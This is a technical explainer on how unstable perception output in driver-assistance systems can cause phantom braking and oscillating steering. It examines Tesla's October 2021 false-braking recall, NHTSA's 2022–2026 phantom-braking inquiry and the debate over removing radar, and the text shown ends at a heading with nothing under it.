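# Phantom braking and oscillating steering caused by unstable vehicle perception

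## How a driving system turns sensor data into braking and steering

Phantom braking is braking by a vehicle's own system when there is no hazard ahead. In oscillating steering, the system turns the wheel back and forth when the lane doesn't require it. Either fault can come from a dirty sensor, a wrong map or a badly tuned controller, but a common suspect is the software that interprets the sensor data. Its output can change from one moment to the next while the road stays the same. For example, it may lose a parked truck for a tenth of a second or briefly mistake a bridge for a stopped car. Whether anyone in the car feels such an error depends on the processing steps between the error and the brakes, and on which driving function is running.

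### What each function may do

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard, but only when a crash ahead looks imminent. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classifies ACC and lane centring as continuous assistance and AEB as a momentary intervention. The driver is responsible throughout, even when ACC and lane centring run together.

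SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines Levels 0 to 5, excludes AEB from those levels because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. An ACC user who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The system performs the whole driving task, including avoiding crashes, only at Levels 3 to 5, where it is called an automated driving system (ADS). According to NHTSA, consumers cannot yet buy a car with an ADS, so only robotaxis and test vehicles have one.

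AEB also brakes much harder than ACC, whose deceleration is limited. The international standard for ACC, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018), does not require it to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. The original text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an approval rule for passenger cars and light vans, requires AEB to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h and to demand at least 5.0 m/s² of braking, about half the pull of gravity, once it has detected an imminent collision. The driver can override it by steering or by flooring the accelerator. The US rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) extends to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, including motorway speeds, where an unexpected stop is hardest for the traffic behind to handle.

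The same false detection (a reported object that is not there, or not in the vehicle's path) may cause a mild, puzzling slowdown under adaptive cruise control (ACC) and a jolt under automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a robotaxi with no one at the wheel, nobody can press the accelerator to cancel the braking.

### From sensor frame to command

Processing starts with a frame, which is one camera image, one radar sweep, or one lidar scan. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network called the detector finds the objects in the frame. For each object, it outputs a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a box with a position, size and heading, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

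Radar can measure speed directly, but a single camera image or ordinary lidar scan cannot. The tracker therefore links detections of the same object across successive frames into a track, and estimates the object's speed and direction from its past positions, called the tracking history. Autoware, an open-source driving system described in *X-CAR* (2022), makes these estimates with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be now, compares the prediction with the new detection, and takes a weighted average of the two. Detection and tracking together produce the perception output, which consists of the presence, class, position, speed and confidence of each object, and the same kind of data for lanes.

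The next step is prediction. In Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, a prediction module estimates each obstacle's path and speed (*Moving Forward*, 2024). The planning module combines these estimates with a detailed map to produce a trajectory, which is a path with speeds and accelerations specified along it.

The last step turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares how Autoware and Apollo do this. Both offer a PID controller for speed, which responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. For steering, Autoware offers either "pure pursuit", which aims the car at a point further along the path, or model predictive control, which computes the best series of commands over a short horizon and applies the first. Apollo's standard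 steering controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which balances the error in following the path against the effort of correcting it. All of these controllers try to follow whatever trajectory they receive, including any sudden jumps in it.

The steps run at different rates. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second, radar 10 to 30 and lidar 10 to 20, so software that fuses them has to buffer and interpolate. Detection and planning often run 10 or 20 times a second, and the final commands go out faster. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) reports that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, detects lanes and makes a steering decision 20 times a second and sends messages to the steering 100 times a second, so each decision goes out as five messages. Real vehicles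 can fall short of their nominal rates. On one Level 4 vehicle in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the lidar delivered roughly 10 scans a second, but the software that finds the car's position on its map averaged only 7.5 updates a second.

Driving performance also depends on what the controller does between perception results. In the simulations in *Beyond Planning* (2026), a system that normally ran at 20 Hz kept its driving score with perception slowed to 5 Hz if a fast control network continued to update the command between results. The score collapsed when the system held each command until the next result.

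### The forms of flicker

Flicker is a perception output that changes back and forth over consecutive frames although the scene has not changed in that way. It takes several forms, and the planned path can do the same thing one step further down the chain:

- Presence: the car ahead is in the output, missing from the next frame, and back in the one after.
- Class: a roadside sign is a pedestrian in one frame and a sign in the next.
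- Speed: a parked van has a speed of 0, then 5 m/s, then 0 again.
- Position: the box around a car in the next lane jumps half a metre towards the vehicle's own lane and back.
- Planned path: the trajectory passes a stopped van on the left in one cycle and halts behind it in the next.

One form of instability readily causes another. If a box jumps by half a metre between two lidar scans a tenth of a second apart, a stationary object appears to move at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A tracker that averages over many frames will report a lower speed, but seldom zero. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) show two such cases in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*. In one, fluctuating confidence makes a box flicker, and the tracker links the wrong boxes together and calculates an abnormal speed. In the other, the box around a stationary vehicle shakes, and the system predicts that the vehicle will merge into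 traffic. The researchers attribute instability to sensor noise, slight changes in the scene, the sensitivity of the network, and computing operations that do not always give exactly the same result for the same input.

Class flicker can be substantial. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that between 16% and 29% of pixels in drone video changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. The drone's own movement caused some of these changes, but correcting for it lowered one method's average across five scenes only from 30% to 26%. These figures do not carry over directly to cars, which have different cameras and software.

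Path flicker can arise even when perception is steady. Many planners generate several candidate paths and pick the one with the highest score. When two score almost equally, the choice can alternate between them. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measures flicker as the distance between the end points of two consecutive plans, after adjusting for the time step. At intersections, this distance averaged 3.65 m for a model designed to produce diverse predictions and 0.58 m for a simple rule-based driver model. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attributes unstable control and unwanted oscillation to planners that use only the current frame. It measures the gap between successive plans, averaged over a whole dataset. By that measure, the planner *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) still shows gaps of 1.04 m at a four-second horizon and 1.60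 m at six seconds. A gap several seconds ahead may not move the steering wheel immediately, and some replanning is appropriate because traffic changes.

### Why a good detector can still flicker

These problems may not show up in a detector's test results. The usual score, average precision, compares the detections in each frame with hand-labelled boxes and pools the results without regard to their order. Suppose a detector misses a car in ten of 100 frames. If all ten misses come at the start, while the car is still far off, the track begins late and then runs smoothly. If every tenth frame is a miss, the detector repeatedly loses the car throughout the approach. Average precision is the same in both cases. Tracking scores do not solve this, because a good tracker hides much of the instability in its input detections.

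Wang and colleagues built a Stability Index. For each object in two consecutive frames, it multiplies the steadiness of the detector's confidence by the average steadiness of the box's location, size and heading. They tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public set of driving recordings. TransFusion was the most accurate on vehicles, scoring 79.0, and had a stability score of 82.3. DSVT was almost as accurate, at 78.8, and more stable, at 84.9. CenterPoint was the least stable of the eleven, although it was more accurate than three of the others.

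They conclude that accuracy and stability show no evident correlation, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Across the eleven detectors, the accuracy and stability scores for vehicles correlate at about 0.83, so the more accurate detectors are generally steadier. There are still enough exceptions that it is unsafe to judge a particular detector's stability by its accuracy when choosing one.

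The standard accuracy score for lane detection has a related problem. It counts predicted points that fall within 20 pixels of the true line, and gives distant points the same weight as near ones, although near ones matter more for steering. On one common test set, SCNN scored 89% and PolyLaneNet 72%, but Sato and Chen found that the two models kept a simulated car about equally well centred, with PolyLaneNet slightly better. They also report correlations of −0.55 or below between the standard scores and the car's drift from the lane centre. A useful score should correlate negatively with drift, because less drift is better, so these correlations are hard to use as evidence for their view that the scores mislead.

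### How a threshold turns a small change into a full one

Confidence and the estimated distance to an object vary smoothly, but at certain points the software has to convert a smooth quantity into a yes or a no. For example, a detector might pass on only objects with a confidence above 0.5. If a car's confidence slips from 0.52 to 0.48, the network's output has barely changed, but the planner now receives an empty lane instead of a car ahead. Moving the threshold only changes which objects are close to it, and raising it also discards more real hazards.

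AEB adds a second threshold, because a collision either counts as imminent or does not. Two quantities commonly inform that judgement. Time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed:

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v}$$

A car closing at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a stopped vehicle 50 m ahead has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. The other quantity is the constant deceleration that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out:

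$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

In the same example, the required deceleration is 400 divided by 100, or 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well within what the brakes can do. Both formulas assume that the object keeps its present speed.

When one car follows another 45 m behind and both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the closing speed is zero and no collision is coming. If the leading car's tracked speed drops to 15 m/s for a few frames, although the car has not slowed, the time to collision becomes 3 seconds and the required deceleration 2.5 m/s². If the tracked speed drops to zero, as it might when the tracker confuses the car with a roadside object, the figures become 1.5 seconds and 10 m/s². That is more than the 8.8 m/s² or so that tyres can manage on what the UN regulation defines as a dry road. Errors in speed are especially harmful because doubling the closing speed halves the time to collision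 but quadruples the required deceleration.

Once the threshold is crossed, the UN regulation requires the system to demand at least 5.0 m/s² of braking and lets it abort when the conditions for a collision have passed. A flickering detection can therefore switch hard braking on and then off again. Half a second at 5.0 m/s² takes 9 km/h off the speed. Designers can reduce this switching with filters or hysteresis (a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off), but these generally delay braking somewhat when the hazard is real.

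### Stated and suspected causes

A driver who feels the car brake for no apparent reason cannot tell what caused it. A steady false detection lasting two seconds, a flickering speed estimate, a wrong speed limit in the map and a real hazard that the driver missed all feel much the same. Telling them apart requires comparing the perception output for each frame with the brake command in the vehicle's log. Manufacturers hold these logs and keep most of them confidential.

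It therefore helps to grade explanations by who gave them. A stated cause is one that the manufacturer or an official investigator has published, and a suspected cause is one that others have inferred from complaints, timing or outside analysis. If complaints rise in the weeks after a software update, it is reasonable to suspect the update, but the timing alone cannot show whether it changed the detector, the tracker or the braking threshold.

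Official files often don't identify a cause. When NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a case, the public summary may contain little more than an allegation and a count of reports. A typical example is NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), on an unrelated petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, which lists four reports and an estimated 1,000 vehicles but no cause. NHTSA can also close a case without identifying a cause. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency ended that inquiry citing low demonstrated hazard, a judgement about danger that doesn't explain why the cars braked.

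A manufacturer's stated cause may be incomplete, since the manufacturer may prefer a narrow explanation and publish only a sentence of it. But the manufacturer has had access to the logs. Without them, complaints can show that cars braked unexpectedly, but not why. Flicker would explain the braking, but so would several other faults.

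## Tesla's October 2021 recall for false emergency braking

On Sunday 24 October 2021, Tesla owners who had received new driver-assistance software the night before began reporting that their cars sounded collision warnings and braked hard for no reason. Within a week, Tesla had explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls vehicles. According to the report, the fault began at a computer chip and produced a false speed reading, which triggered the brakes. NHTSA numbered the recall 21V-846.

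The public may have this explanation only because of a dispute over recall filings. *Tesla software recall may head off fight with US regulators*, an Associated Press story published by Courthouse News, reports that NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 12 October to ask why it had not filed a recall for an earlier change to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, which it had sent to cars over the internet. Two weeks later, Tesla filed a recall for false emergency braking, which it had already fixed the same way. Without that filing, owners might have seen only a new software version number.

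### From a sleeping chip to the brakes

The faulty software was firmware 2021.36.5.2, which drivers knew as FSD Beta 10.3. Tesla sent it to owners in the early-access programme for "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla's form uses only the firmware number, but an NHTSA statement quoted by Claims Journal (2021) confirms that the two names refer to the same release.

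Tesla traced the false braking to the new firmware, which introduced a break in communication between two on-board chips that could occur as the car woke up. One of the chips can be in a low-power sleep state while the car is parked in Sentry Mode, which uses the cameras to watch the surroundings while the owner is away, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to drive itself to its owner. After the break, the neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep ran "less consistently than expected". They could then report negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger false forward-collision warnings and false AEB.

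Tesla said the fault appeared only "under a certain sequence of events". A car that had not woken from either mode, or that had no other vehicles nearby, should have behaved normally. The form lists 100% of the 11,728 recalled cars as having the defect because all of them had run the firmware, but this does not mean that all of them braked falsely. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The software was out for only about a day, and some drivers who felt the braking may not have reported it, so 39 is probably an undercount. Tesla identified the danger as a following vehicle hitting the car from behind.

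The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* describes constant emergency braking in some cars, even when they were following at a safe distance, and quotes one driver's description, "almost undrivable". That fits Tesla's explanation, because a false speed can make any gap look dangerous. AEB is normally always on, and Tesla's form does not limit the fault to times when the car was steering itself, so people steering manually could have experienced it too.

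Tesla's driving computer has two chips, and WikiChip, a reference site on processors, describes a safety unit that checks whether their plans match before the car acts on them. This check can catch an error only if both chips compute the same quantity independently. Tesla's form places the affected video networks on one chip, so there may have been no second estimate of the other car's speed to compare. Tesla did not explain what the safety unit did in these cases.

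### Release, rollback and repair

The form gives an unusually full chronology:

- **Saturday 23 October, late:** Tesla releases firmware 2021.36.5.2.
- **Sunday 24 October, morning:** Reports of false warnings and braking arrive. Within hours Tesla cancels the update on cars that have not installed it. On affected cars it disables forward-collision warning and AEB, reverts to older software, or does both.
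- **Sunday 24 October, evening:** Engineers reproduce the fault, identify the cause and write a corrected version, 2021.36.5.3. Testing runs overnight.
- **Monday 25 October, morning:** Tesla begins sending out the correction and switches the two safety functions back on in cars that have it.
- **Tuesday 26 October:** Tesla decides to file a recall.

In Tesla's first version of the form, dated 29 October, the recall covered 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had already received the correction. The amended form of 22 December raised the total to 11,728 and recorded that all of them had been updated by 12 November.

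The stopgap left some cars without forward-collision warning or AEB for up to a day or so, and their drivers had no automatic help if the car ahead really did stop. It was still a reasonable trade-off, because a driver whose car brakes at random may stop trusting it or switch the system off anyway, and the traffic behind gets no warning.

Tesla diagnosed the cause in a day, but it had much better evidence than timing alone. It wrote that it "deterministically reproduced the condition", meaning that its engineers could trigger the fault at will. They then tried and failed to trigger it in the corrected version. However, this is Tesla's own account, without logs, and the form doesn't state how irregularly the networks ran, how long the false speeds lasted, or what threshold the AEB used.

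### What one false speed does to the braking decision

The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented figures, not a reconstruction of any reported event.

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 m behind another car at the same speed, so the closing speed is zero. Then the perception output contains one false reading: the lead car's velocity is −5 m/s, as if it were reversing down the motorway. The closing speed becomes 30 − (−5), or 35 m/s, and the time to collision is

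$$TTC = \frac{40}{35} \approx 1.1\ \text{s}$$

This is below any usual trigger for emergency braking. The required deceleration is about 15 m/s², well beyond what tyres can deliver. The object's position, lane and classification as a car are all correct, but the error in its speed is enough to trigger emergency braking.

In the example, a negative velocity means that the object is moving over the ground towards the following car. Many systems instead record an object's velocity relative to their own vehicle, so a negative value is normal and means that the gap is shrinking. Under that convention, −5 m/s would give a time to collision of 8 seconds and no reason for hard braking, so the false values would have had to be far more negative to cause the braking that drivers felt. Tesla's form does not state which convention it uses, but it treats the negative values themselves as the error, which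 fits motion over the ground better.

A single bad reading does not have to trigger braking, because a system can wait for several in a row before it acts. In some of these cars, either the false speeds lasted long enough to pass whatever check was in place, or there was no such check.

### Why a video network depends on regular timing

In its form, Tesla states that inconsistent running can produce negative velocities but does not explain how. The mechanism described next is inferred from how such networks generally work, and Tesla has not confirmed it for this case.

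Two months before the recall, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's Autopilot vision team, described at Tesla's AI Day event how its cars estimate speed from camera images. According to the transcript posted by pharath as *Tesla AI day 2021*, the network stores features, which are compressed descriptions of what the cameras saw, in a queue, "say every 27 milliseconds", along with the car's own velocity and acceleration. A video module then combines the stored features to estimate, among other things, how fast other cars are moving. Tesla was removing radar from its cars at the time, and Karpathy showed that the video module's velocity estimates nearly matched the radar's. Without radar, the speed estimate depends on how far things have shifted between two moments and on knowing how much time passed between them.

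Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 40 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s, or 27 cm in each 27-millisecond interval, so the true time to collision is 4 seconds. If the network stalls and the next set of features arrives four intervals after the last, the gap has shrunk by 1.08 m. A calculation that still assumes one interval gives a closing speed of 40 m/s, four times too high, even though every position is correct. Since the following car is moving at 30 m/s, the car ahead appears to be reversing at 10 m/s, with one second left before impact.

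The same timing error has no effect when both cars travel at the same speed, because the gap between them stays constant. In that case, the −5 m/s of the earlier example would also require a position error, and a jump of 95 cm over 27 milliseconds is enough. Averaging over many frames hides such jumps, but less well when frames are missing.

A trained network learns to associate a certain shift in the features with a certain speed, at the frame spacing it saw in training, rather than explicitly dividing the shift by the time between frames. In *BEVDet4D*, Huang and Huang (2022) started with a network that estimated speeds from one set of camera images at a time, with an average velocity error of 0.909 m/s. Adding the previous frame raised the error to 1.544 m/s, partly because the car's own motion makes parked cars appear to move. Correcting for the car's change of position reduced the error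 to 1.186 m/s. The error fell to 0.479 m/s when they had the network predict how far each object had shifted between the two frames instead of its speed. They suspect that the uneven time between frames had made speed harder for the network to learn.

Missing frames cause similar errors. When Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception*, removed half the frames from a camera network's input, its velocity error rose by 54.69%. Giving the network the time elapsed between frames cut the error by 25.13%, which only partly offset the increase. The labelled frames in their data are half a second apart, a much longer gap than in a Tesla, so the percentages don't apply to Tesla's system, though missing frames probably raise its velocity error too. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception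 for Autonomous Driving*, found that networks trained at one frame rate lose accuracy as soon as the input rate differs, even when they have components meant to align frames over time. Slow processing also makes the output outdated, because a result can describe the road as it was up to two processing times earlier by the time a new one replaces it.

A lower frame rate can be harmless if it stays regular. In a warehouse test in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026), tracking was as good at 3 frames a second as at 30. At one frame a second, the score for linking each object to itself over time fell from 43.6% to 27.8%. The score for detecting objects only fell from 43.0% to 42.4%, so here too, scoring each frame separately would have missed the problem. People and carts in a warehouse move slowly, so a car would run into trouble at a much higher frame rate.

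### A fault outside the learned model

Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* list an updated neural network for surrounding vehicles, trained on more data and meant to improve speed estimates for crossing traffic by 20%. They also list a frame rate increase of 1.7 frames a second. Because false vehicle speeds appeared within hours of the update, an outside observer would probably have blamed the new network for the October braking.

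Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3.1 Release Notes*, for the corrected version, list the same new network and higher frame rate as the recalled version. The only difference Tesla named in its recall form was the repaired communication between the chips. Matching release notes don't prove that the networks were identical, but Tesla is unlikely to have retrained and validated a different one in a single night. The simplest reading is that the network that falsely detected reversing cars on Sunday worked acceptably on Monday, once it ran on time, which would show that a learned model's output can become unstable without any change to the model.

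This makes such faults hard to find before release. Engineers can replay thousands of hours of recorded video through a network and score every answer, but if the replay supplies the frames at even intervals, a fault in their timing never appears. The trigger here was how the car had been parked, not anything on the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on the day of the rollback that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" internally, in a post quoted by Insurance Journal (2021). This is a weak defence of trying the software out on public roads, since a test plan could include a routine event like waking from Sentry Mode. But the difficulty he describes is real, and it is one reason to have the car itself monitor the timing of its networks.

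A racing team had a similar problem without changing its detector. According to *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), the team added a step to correct lidar scans for the car's own movement, but did not test it thoroughly with the whole system running. Under full load, the software dropped messages. The lidars scanned 20 times a second, but the detector received fewer than five scans a second, at uneven intervals. Together with other faults in the tracker, this led to very poor perception.

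Recall 21V-846 covers only cars that ran one firmware version for a day or two, so it cannot explain the far more numerous complaints of phantom braking in Teslas that NHTSA began investigating in 2022.

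## The US inquiry into Tesla phantom braking, 2022 to 2026

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened an inquiry into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed sharply for no reason their drivers could see. The inquiry, PE22002, was a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and never went further. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 "without a manufacturer action", so there was no recall. The public file describes fairly well what drivers felt, but contains very little about why the cars slowed.

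### From 354 complaints to closure

When NHTSA opened the case, it had received 354 complaints in the previous nine months about Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. It estimated that 416,000 such cars were on the road, and it knew of no crashes. Owners said the cars braked without warning at highway speed while adaptive cruise control was on, often several times in one drive.

The complaints had more than doubled, to 758, by 4 May 2022, when NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first list of questions. For every incident, the agency asked for the speed before and after, the average and maximum deceleration, any video, and the target the system had detected. The target would be the most useful for finding the cause, because it would show which object in the perception output the car was braking for.

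On 11 July 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla a second letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), requesting updated incident data and measurements from 148 video clips that Tesla had already reviewed. Tesla needed until October to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024) attributes the delay partly to the size of the datasets and the need to review incident telemetry by hand.

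By the time NHTSA closed the case, it estimated that the inquiry covered 695,000 cars. The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900, about one for every 27 cars, and no crashes, injuries or deaths. The table with these counts also lists 3,547 "unique VIN's" (vehicle identification numbers), but NHTSA doesn't say which reports this figure covers. If it covers all of them, half a percent of the cars produced about seven reports each, and either the fault was concentrated in particular cars or on particular roads, or some owners reported it persistently.

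The closing document also gives 314 as the total number of complaints on the day the inquiry opened, but the opening document lists 354, each by complaint number. NHTSA doesn't explain the difference. It may have later discarded duplicates or complaints about something else.

The inquiry's subject also narrowed. The 2022 letter covered false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking and emergency braking that failed to happen. When NHTSA closed the inquiry, it described the defect as an unrequested slowdown that occurs only with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged. It distinguished this from AEB, which gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes. Not every complaint fits NHTSA's description of the defect. *NHTSA Complaint #11450616*, one of the 354 complaints, as republished by VehicleFlaws, describes a Model 3 on cruise control that "regularly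 sounds an alert" before braking hard.

NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard and the fall in complaints as reasons for closing the inquiry. It added that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that the agency may act again if circumstances change.

### How hard the cars braked

In the typical complaint, a car travelling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the car neither stopped nor left its lane.

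Losing 10 mph (4.5 m/s) over three seconds is an average deceleration of only 1.5 m/s², which feels like lifting off the accelerator and touching the brake. Losing 15 mph in two seconds takes 3.4 m/s², firm enough to throw a phone off the seat. Losing 20 mph in one second would take 8.9 m/s², slightly more than the UN regulation's figure for tyres on a dry road, so few if any cars can have lost the most speed in the shortest time.

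Individual accounts fall between these extremes. An owner quoted in Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA requests Tesla response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* reported slowing from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second. That is a deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s², about what the UN regulation requires of emergency braking. The owner in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11452515* (2022) was at 75 mph at the top of an entrance ramp when the car slowed to about 65 mph, and the owner then pressed the accelerator. If the slowdown took two seconds, the deceleration was 2.2 m/s². These are startled people's estimates, and a driver who guesses one second when braking lasted two doubles the calculated deceleration.

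### The gap left to the car behind

The danger in phantom braking comes mainly from behind, and simple arithmetic shows how much room the following driver needs. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (about 67 mph). The car in front loses some speed and then holds the lower speed. The driver behind reacts after a delay $r$ and then brakes in exactly the same way. Every part of the slowdown happens $r$ seconds later in the second car, so the gap shrinks by

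$$\Delta d = \Delta v \times r$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed lost.

| Speed lost by the car in front | Gap lost if the follower reacts in 1.5 s | Gap lost if the follower reacts in 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 7 m | 11 m |
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 10 m | 17 m |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 13 m | 22 m |

In the worst case here, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a 60 m gap and has 38 m left, while a driver one second behind starts with 30 m and has 8 m left. A driver half a second behind starts with 15 m. If the car in front loses 15 mph, that driver comes within 5 m of it when reacting in 1.5 seconds and hits it when reacting in 2.5 seconds.

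The formula assumes that the following vehicle can brake as hard as the one in front, which a loaded truck often can't. If the car loses 20 mph in one second and a truck behind it brakes at only 4 m/s² after a 1.5-second delay, the gap shrinks by 19 m instead of 13 m. The gap shrinks less if the driver in front presses the accelerator, because the car speeds up again, sometimes before the driver behind has reacted.

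NHTSA concluded that the braking did not shrink the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. Calculations for vehicles following at ordinary distances support this, but the lack of any known crash in 25,900 reports is better evidence. Some crashes may have gone unrecognized, since a driver who runs into the back of a Tesla will usually take the blame and may never learn that the car braked by itself. Avoiding a collision also depends on the following driver paying attention. After two hard brakings in one day, the owner in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11472431* wrote that the worse one could have been fatal with a car close behind, and stopped using cruise control in moderate traffic.

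### The argument over radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the US. The nine months of complaints in NHTSA's opening document begin that same month, so owners and reporters suspected that removing the radar had caused the braking. But Tesla had presented the removal partly as a fix for false braking.

Radar had long caused phantom braking. When Tesla was preparing to rely more on radar, Fortune (2016) reported that the bottom of a soda can on the road could look like a large and dangerous object. Tesla planned to have its cars collect a "whitelist" of harmless signs and bridges, and not to brake on radar until its data showed that false braking would be rare.

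Karpathy made the case against radar at a computer vision conference in June 2021, two months before his AI Day talk. *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021) reports that he described false readings from manhole covers and overpasses, which arise because radar resolves height poorly. A bridge and a stopped truck are both stationary and return strong echoes, so radar can't easily tell them apart without knowing how high the echoes come from. A viewer's notes on the talk, HackMD's *Tesla Vision*, list false slowdowns at bridges as a very common problem with the older software.

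In the other example from Tesla's head of AI, a car ahead braked very hard, and the radar tracker lost it and picked it up again several times. A poster in a Tesla Motors Club forum thread, *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking*, pointed out that this made the braking uneven but was not phantom braking, since the hazard was real. It is still a case of presence flicker affecting the brakes.

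It is weaker as an argument against radar itself. In the same thread, another poster quotes Karpathy as saying that engineers could have adjusted the tracker and looked into "why is it dropping tracks and so on", but that this would be effort spent on a system that was "not really barking up the right tree". So the fault lay at least partly in tracking software that Tesla had chosen not to improve. The camera system's output flickered too. In Karpathy's test with a stationary trailer, the posters read the chart as showing that the camera system first responded at 180 m but was steady only from about 145 m, compared with 110 m for the older system with radar.

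That is still a real gain, because stopping from 30 m/s takes braking of 4.1 m/s² within 110 m but only 3.1 m/s² within 145 m. But a system that reacts at longer range also has to act on weaker evidence. A distant trailer that is partly in the lane and detected only intermittently is hard to tell from a shadow that the network briefly takes for a trailer. If Tesla lowered the threshold for braking so that its cars would slow earlier and more gently for real obstacles, they would probably also slow more often for false ones. Tesla has not published the threshold, so this remains a guess.

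Karpathy argued that a much worse sensor eventually does harm. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes him as saying that cameras were about 100 times better than radar, which was by then contributing noise. This is reasonable, because a system that fuses two sensors has to decide which to trust when they disagree, and a wrong decision can make the car treat a bridge over the road as an obstacle in it. Radar had nevertheless helped to train the network that replaced it. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla used radar data to check the labels on its training videos, and treated disagreement between camera and radar as one of more than 200 signs that a detection needed correcting.

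In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University says Tesla's justification for relying on cameras makes sense, since cameras have closed much of the gap in measuring depth. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that sells a rival camera method, counters that a network that infers distance from visual cues can confuse an adult at 50 m with a child at 25 m. If an estimate switched between those two readings, the estimated time to collision would halve and double from frame to frame. Radar would avoid this error because it measures distance directly.

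Reports from after Tesla removed radar mostly point to more false braking. 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, a 2022 post by Brad Templeton, says that many owners found phantom braking much more frequent without radar. It also lists Karpathy's later reasons for removing sensors, which include cost, supply chains and software complexity as well as accuracy. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that engineers had looked for a way to talk Musk out of it. They feared crashes from missed hazards when rain or sun blinded the cameras. Carscoops says that Tesla later disabled the radar in cars that already had it, and that owners reported more phantom braking.

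The best evidence comes from NHTSA, which had Tesla's data. In its closing document, it found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the move to cameras in mid-2021. This carries more weight than owners' impressions, but it is a cautious statement about timing, and the move also coincided with a change of model year, many new owners and frequent software releases. The obvious test would compare false slowdowns per mile of cruise control use in cars with and without working radar. In a 2022 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data this requires, including each car's hardware version and the miles it had covered with the system engaged. If anyone made the comparison, the result is not public.

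Radar and cameras probably each produced different false alarms. Karpathy could be right that removing radar stopped the slowdowns at bridges, and owners could also be right that their new cars braked more often overall.

The dispute has since moved to another inquiry. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* reports that in July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for the records behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The inquiry concerns nine crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with Full Self-Driving engaged, so it also involves hazards that cameras may miss. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Musk acknowledged that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that combining ordinary radar with cameras made the system less safe. The document's contents are not public, and its title is poor evidence of what Tesla knew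 about phantom braking.

### Shadows and oncoming trucks

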